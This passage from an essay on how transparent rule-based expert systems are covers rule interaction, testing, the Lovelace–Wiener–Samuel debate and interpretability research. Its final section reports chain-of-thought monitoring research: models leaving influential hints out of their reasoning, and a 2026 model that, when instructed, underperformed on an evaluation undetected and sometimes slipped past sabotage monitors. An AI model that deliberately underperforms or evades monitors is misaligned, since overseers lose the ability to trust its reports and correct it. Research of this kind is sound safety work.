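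This removes more false alarms, but the method can combine two conditions only if no other rule might change the relevant data in between. Suppose a bank charges a customer for a new card and warns anyone whose balance is too low to cover a charge. The starting balance is a poor guide to the balance a few steps later, because the charge changes it. Lee and Ling point out that rules often change the data that other rules test, so the simple version of their method has to discard many conditions. They improve on it by keeping conditions on data that the rules can change only a limited number of times, but identifying that data is as hard as the original problem.

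Termination is also undecidable for existential rules, the subject of *Do Repeat Yourself* (2023). The conclusions of these rules can introduce objects that were not in the data. For example, a program that mechanically applied the rule that every person has a parent who is also a person would create a parent, then a grandparent, and so on forever. In practice, researchers check for forms of acyclicity that guarantee termination, but a rule set that fails such a check may still terminate.

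A test that rejects some harmless rules can still be useful. Lee and Ling suggest that it leaves the engineer fewer rules to examine by hand. How much work this saves depends on how many of the test's reports are false alarms. If it reports half of all pairs, the engineer is not much better off. Baralis and Widom's method is more useful than the one it improves on because it clears more harmless pairs while giving the same guarantee.

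### The number of test cases

If analysis leaves some rules in doubt, an expert can run the program and check the results, but checking every combination of conditions is practical only for a small system. Five yes-or-no conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which take about half an hour to check at a minute each. Thirty conditions have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take about 2,000 years of nonstop work at the same rate.

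A modern computer running a million cases a second could finish all of them in about 18 minutes. With 60 conditions, it would need more than 36,000 years. Even with 30 conditions, a person or program has to judge the results. A program can detect some failures by itself, such as a parcel with no route or with two. It can detect that a battery should have gone by sea only if it already contains the correct answer for that case, and a program with the correct answers for a billion cases would have little need for the rules.

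Most of the billion combinations never occur, because customers order similar computers, patients with one symptom often have certain others, and many combinations are impossible. A few hundred well-chosen cases may therefore represent nearly everything a system will handle in a year. This is why testing is useful at all, and why MYCIN's builders could learn something from ten cases of meningitis.

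The argument works best for common cases, but many rules exist for rare ones. An exception that applies to one order in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a random sample of 50. R1 passed a test on 50 orders and then drew complaints for months, which shows how much such a sample can miss. Engineers can add unusual cases, as Yu and colleagues did for MYCIN, but only those they think of.

Dividing the program into subtasks also reduces the number of cases to test. If 30 conditions fall into six separate subtasks of five, an engineer can test each subtask on its own, which takes 6 × 32 = 192 cases. If the subtasks are not quite separate, and each passes one yes-or-no fact to the next, the last five each have six conditions to test, and the total rises only to 32 + 5 × 64 = 352.

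These totals are correct only if the engineer knows everything that passes from one subtask to another. R1's subtasks shared an unfinished configuration with dozens of parts, rather than a single fact. A test of one subtask would have had to start from a representative range of unfinished configurations. Earlier rules determined what those could look like, so changing one of those rules could make the tests out of date.

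### Comparing rules with known results

Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, criticises developers who assume they can understand a program by watching it run. He considers watching an incomplete strategy for maintenance. He surveys tools that record which parts of a program tests have used. These could at least show an engineer which rules no test has reached, but running a rule once does not establish how it behaves in combination with others.

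One system in his survey, QMOD/HT4, compared a theory with known results by searching for consistent explanations. Menzies illustrates it with two invented economists who disagree about whether higher foreign sales raise or lower company profits. The program starts from what people have observed:

1. Foreign sales have risen and domestic sales have fallen. Investor confidence and wage restraint have gone up, and inflation has gone down.
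2. The program finds every chain of causes in the combined theory that leads from the sales figures to one of the other three changes.
3. It separates chains that assume higher profits from chains that assume lower profits, since both cannot be true at once.
4. With higher profits, the theory explains all three changes. With lower profits, it explains only two.

This gives some reason to prefer the economist who thinks foreign sales raise profits, though only for this set of observations. Researchers applied the same method to published theories about how nerves and glands affect each other. According to Menzies, they found errors that nobody had noticed in theories from refereed international journals, using the data published to support those theories. The authors and referees could read every statement in the theories, but the errors appeared when a program worked out what the statements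 implied together and compared this with the evidence.

All such checks need knowledge of their own. The route table is more useful if the checker knows which parcels cannot exist, and QMOD/HT4 needed a list of results that people trusted. Menzies calls this the recursive maintenance problem. If engineers use one store of knowledge to maintain another, they may need a third to maintain the first. He also cites an expert system, described by Compton and colleagues, that always needed one more important addition. Each addition to a system like that is a reason to repeat the checks, and sometimes to change the checker.

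## Later arguments about whether programs made of rules are transparent

A program like CHECK is useful to engineers mainly because rules can lead to results their authors did not expect. The common belief that a computer only does what somebody has programmed it to do seems to exclude such results. This belief is more than a century older than expert systems.

### Does a computer only do what it is told?

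The best-known version comes from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published an English translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". According to *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reprints the passage, people were still unsure at the time how important the invention was. Her argument has roughly this form:

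1. The engine performs only the operations that people order it to perform.
2. People can order an operation only if they know how to describe it.
3. Therefore the engine does not originate anything.

The conclusion is about who deserves credit for a result, and it does not imply that whoever gave the orders already knew the result. The same note by Lovelace sets out steps for calculating a series called the Bernoulli numbers, and running those steps would be pointless if their author could already list the numbers.

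Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, a variant of Lovelace's remark. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls this reading of Lovelace peculiar, since originating something is different from surprising someone. That is a fair defence of Lovelace, but an engineer about to change a rule is concerned with surprise. Turing blamed the belief on the assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. A person can, for example, know all four of the parcel office's rules without noticing that they allow a battery to travel by air.

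In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the belief in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was mainly concerned with time:

1. A machine can finish a task much faster than people can follow what it is doing.
2. People can prevent a harmful result only if they understand what the machine is doing while they can still stop it.
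3. They may be able to understand any machine eventually, but nothing guarantees that they will do so before it finishes.
4. Therefore people can lose effective control of a machine that they built and could, in principle, understand.

Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The instruction is short and clear, but the owner failed to work out its consequences.

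Wiener's other evidence was a set of programs at IBM that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives each possible move a score by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight. A learning program also goes back over past games and changes the weights to those that best match the games it won. In this invented example, the weights for pieces and mobility change from 5 and 1 to 3 and 2:

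| Move | Pieces gained | Mobility gained | Score before learning | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The program plays Move A before learning and Move B afterwards. The programmer wrote the method for changing the weights, but the new weights depend on the games.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. The extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contain the core of his argument:

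1. A machine has no will, and unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.
3. Therefore a machine cannot do anything until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes a few words missing from those extracts. In them, Samuel names Wiener as the person he is contradicting. Samuel (1962) later called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*.

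Wiener and Samuel could have agreed on every fact about the checkers program. Each of its moves followed from the instructions Samuel had written and the games it had played. Samuel had not foreseen all of those moves, which helped the program beat him. This is consistent with his second premise, because people can specify a rule without deriving everything that follows from it. Samuel's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a computer works by magic, but it does not answer Wiener's main worry, which would remain even if machines had no will.

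Expert systems show the same gap without any learning. R1 only followed its rules, yet the experts who had supplied those rules looked at its output and asked how it could have done that. Wiener's explanation fits this case only partly. The main difficulty was that there were too many possible combinations of facts and rules for anyone to work through in advance. Speed mattered less, because a doctor had time to reject MYCIN's advice and plant staff could check R1's diagrams before assembling anything. An error in a rarely used rule could still go unnoticed for months, as in Wiener's bottle factory, until an order came in that used the rule.

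### How AI safety writers ranked methods

By the 2010s, writers on AI safety were comparing rules with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that a program adjusts during training. A rule in English looked very clear by comparison.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts with a bank that uses a learning algorithm to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But statistics show that it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may be unable to find out why. If it uses a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses, which can stand in for race.

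A decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches an answer. Each path can be written as an IF-THEN rule, but only one path applies to any case. The tree therefore needs no conflict resolution, and no rule overwrites another's result. A Bayesian network, like the influence diagrams that Heckerman and Horvitz favoured, links facts with arrows and stores probabilities for them. Neither works like MYCIN or XCON, so the ranking does not automatically apply to expert systems.

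Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not discuss how the comparison changes as a tree grows. A full tree with 30 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a billion paths, though an auditor with one applicant's file would need to follow only one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did list predictability as a separate requirement from transparency, and compared it to the legal principle that judges should follow past decisions, which lets people plan their lives around the law. Later in the chapter, in discussing more general AI, they pointed out that designers may be unable to predict what a system will do in detail. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its particular moves, because a program limited to moves they could predict would have played no better than they did. The programmers could still be confident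 that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) gave a broader ranking of systems by transparency. Luke Muehlhauser wrote this blog post when he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He described what he called a common view, but did not claim that it was a consensus or endorse all of it. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting its inside allows further checks. The view also holds that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones but less widely used.

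Muehlhauser supported the ranking mostly with quotations. In one, from 1988, Julia Galliers praises theories written as logical axioms because their "properties, interrelationships and inferences are open to examination". She contrasts them with ordinary computer code, in which important properties belong to the whole system and nobody can study one aspect alone. Davis and King had made almost the same complaint about production rules. The two judgements are compatible because production rules, unlike logical axioms, may depend on order and erase earlier results. Ranking "logic-based" systems first is therefore weaker evidence that rules like XCON's are transparent than it appears.

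Logic also makes formal verification easier, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it on parts of flight control systems, pacemakers and other software. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher John Fox as saying that the proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet. If clerks routing parcels forgot to specify that batteries must not go by air, a proof that every parcel gets exactly one route would not stop batteries from being sent that way.

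Muehlhauser considers the size of a rule set in the first of three open questions at the end of the post. He suggests that a system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, then asks what happens with 100,000 of each. He does not try to answer, and he does not mention XCON, which had reached about 10,000 rules a quarter of a century earlier. Going from 200 rules to 100,000 raises the number of possible pairs of rules from 19,900 to about 5 billion. In a footnote, he adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

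He thought the large Bayesian network might have one advantage, since a user could at least ask what it "believes" about something. He also asked whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, and how much transparency depends on the quality of the interface. MYCIN is evidence that the interface matters a good deal, since doctors could read its LISP rules only through the team's translator.

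Muehlhauser also posted a summary on a discussion forum, where *Transparency in safety-critical systems* drew a range of replies. One commenter argued that transparency does not help with a system that is complex enough, however transparently people design it. The commenter proposed building a system in layers and verifying each layer, which would avoid testing every combination of inputs. Someone replied that this depends on transparency, because engineers have to see the structure to prove that each part works and then that the parts work together. R1's subtasks illustrate both points, since they made the rules easier to check, but only for someone who knew what passed between the subtasks.

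Another commenter thought that seeing a program's code could make a review worse. Names and comments suggest what a piece of code is for, so a reviewer may not notice that somebody later gave it another purpose. The commenter preferred to have two separate teams build the same system and test each other's version without seeing its code. Rules carry the same danger, as the drifting meaning of "significance" in MYCIN showed.

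The reply to this proposal used quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, as its example. Quicksort will almost certainly look fast when tested on 1,000 large random lists, but rare inputs make the basic version extremely slow. Sorting a million items typically takes tens of millions of comparisons, but in the worst case it takes about 500 billion. An attacker who reads the code can construct such a list. The first commenter answered that a competent tester would not rely on random lists. That is true, but testers usually know which unusual lists to try because they know how the method works.

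None of these commenters offered measurements of how well people understand rule sets of different sizes. Those came from research on machine learning.

### Models that people can work through

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton separated several properties that researchers had been calling interpretability. A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. It is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. The distinction is close to the one between reading each rule and predicting what the rules do together. Lipton concluded that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

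XCON was largely decomposable, since an engineer could read the RL02 rule and say what each of its fourteen conditions was for. But it was not simulatable, because nobody could work through thousands of rules on paper for one order in a reasonable time. Lipton's definition of simulatability does not require anyone to predict the output for every possible input in advance, which would be harder still.

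Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) is the best-known argument for using models that people can understand. Rudin objects to the common alternative of keeping a complicated model and building a simpler one to explain it. She argues that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. She also disputes the assumption that a simple model must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests.

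Her main example predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A program learned this list of rules from data on defendants in Florida:

1. IF the person is a man aged 18 to 20, THEN predict arrest.
2. ELSE IF the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
3. ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict arrest.
4. ELSE predict no arrest.

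Rudin reports that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A defendant could check the list's prediction in seconds and object that its first rule treats men and women differently.

The order of the list matters, but it is visible, and only one rule decides each case. Moving Rule 3 to the top would not change any prediction, because the first three rules all predict arrest. If one of them predicted no arrest, its position could matter, and a reader would have to check for overlaps as an engineer does with XCON's rules, but this is easy with four lines. Rudin's case therefore strongly supports small models, and she treats keeping a model small as part of making it interpretable. Her case gives no reason to expect that a program with 6,200 rules would be easy to predict.

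Isaac Lage, Emily Chen and colleagues (2019) tested what makes rule sets hard to use in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and showed them rules about invented subjects, such as which food or medicine suited an alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had 2 to 10 lines. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or decide whether it would still be correct if the facts changed.

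Participants generally took longer to use more complex rule sets. The effect on accuracy was less clear, which suggests that people mostly coped by taking more time. Newly defined concepts slowed participants more than repeated terms did. Expert systems rely heavily on such concepts. In the parcel office, "hazardous" is one, because a reader has to find Rule 1 before applying Rule 2. Questions about a change in the facts were the hardest of the three tasks and the closest to what an engineer has to do when maintaining rules.

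Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found a larger problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, though they studied formulas instead of rules. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants saw apartment prices predicted by a formula. The formula used two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it worked. Those who could see the two-fact formula were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a formula worked made participants less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

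Both studies tested people with no training in the systems they were shown, so they probably underestimate what XCON's maintainers could do after a year of practice. They also used at most ten rules or eight facts. Their results can't be extrapolated linearly to thousands of rules, because maintainers of a large system do not read it from beginning to end. The experiments do show that size and intermediate concepts affect people even when every rule fits on one screen.

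### Human-written rules under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI from ordinary software by whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An introductory passage excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically.

This does not exclude every expert system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025), which are not binding, count systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts as AI. Their example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which would include MYCIN. The guidelines place some simpler programs outside the definition, including a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed, human-written method. Such a program can still surprise its author, as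 Deep Blue did. The definition depends on how a system produces its outputs, so a system outside it may still be large, hard to change and hard to predict.

### A language model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles MYCIN's replies to WHY and HOW, but MYCIN built those replies from the history tree, which recorded the rules as the interpreter tried them. A language model generates its chain of thought as it does the rest of its text, by calculations on numerical weights. In later steps, the model can use what it has already written, so the chain of thought is often informative, but it may not include everything that affected the answer.

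In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured some of what such text leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A comparable omission in MYCIN would have been a rule that contributed to a diagnosis but did not appear in the history tree.

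OpenAI researchers co-wrote another 2025 paper, which called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch what AI systems do, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). OpenAI's own tests have since given that description some support. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

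Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not how often it does it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and found no sign of reasoning hidden in a secret code within ordinary text. The tests mainly measured whether a monitor could catch bad behaviour. A monitor can catch sabotage from an incomplete account that mentions it, so the results do not directly measure how faithfully the text records the computation.

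MYCIN's explanations also had gaps, and they could not give reasons that were missing from its rules. A language model asked about tetracycline can easily explain that the drug stains children's teeth, but that fact may not be what led the model to its advice.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes the next word. The safety experts who objected feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures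 Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
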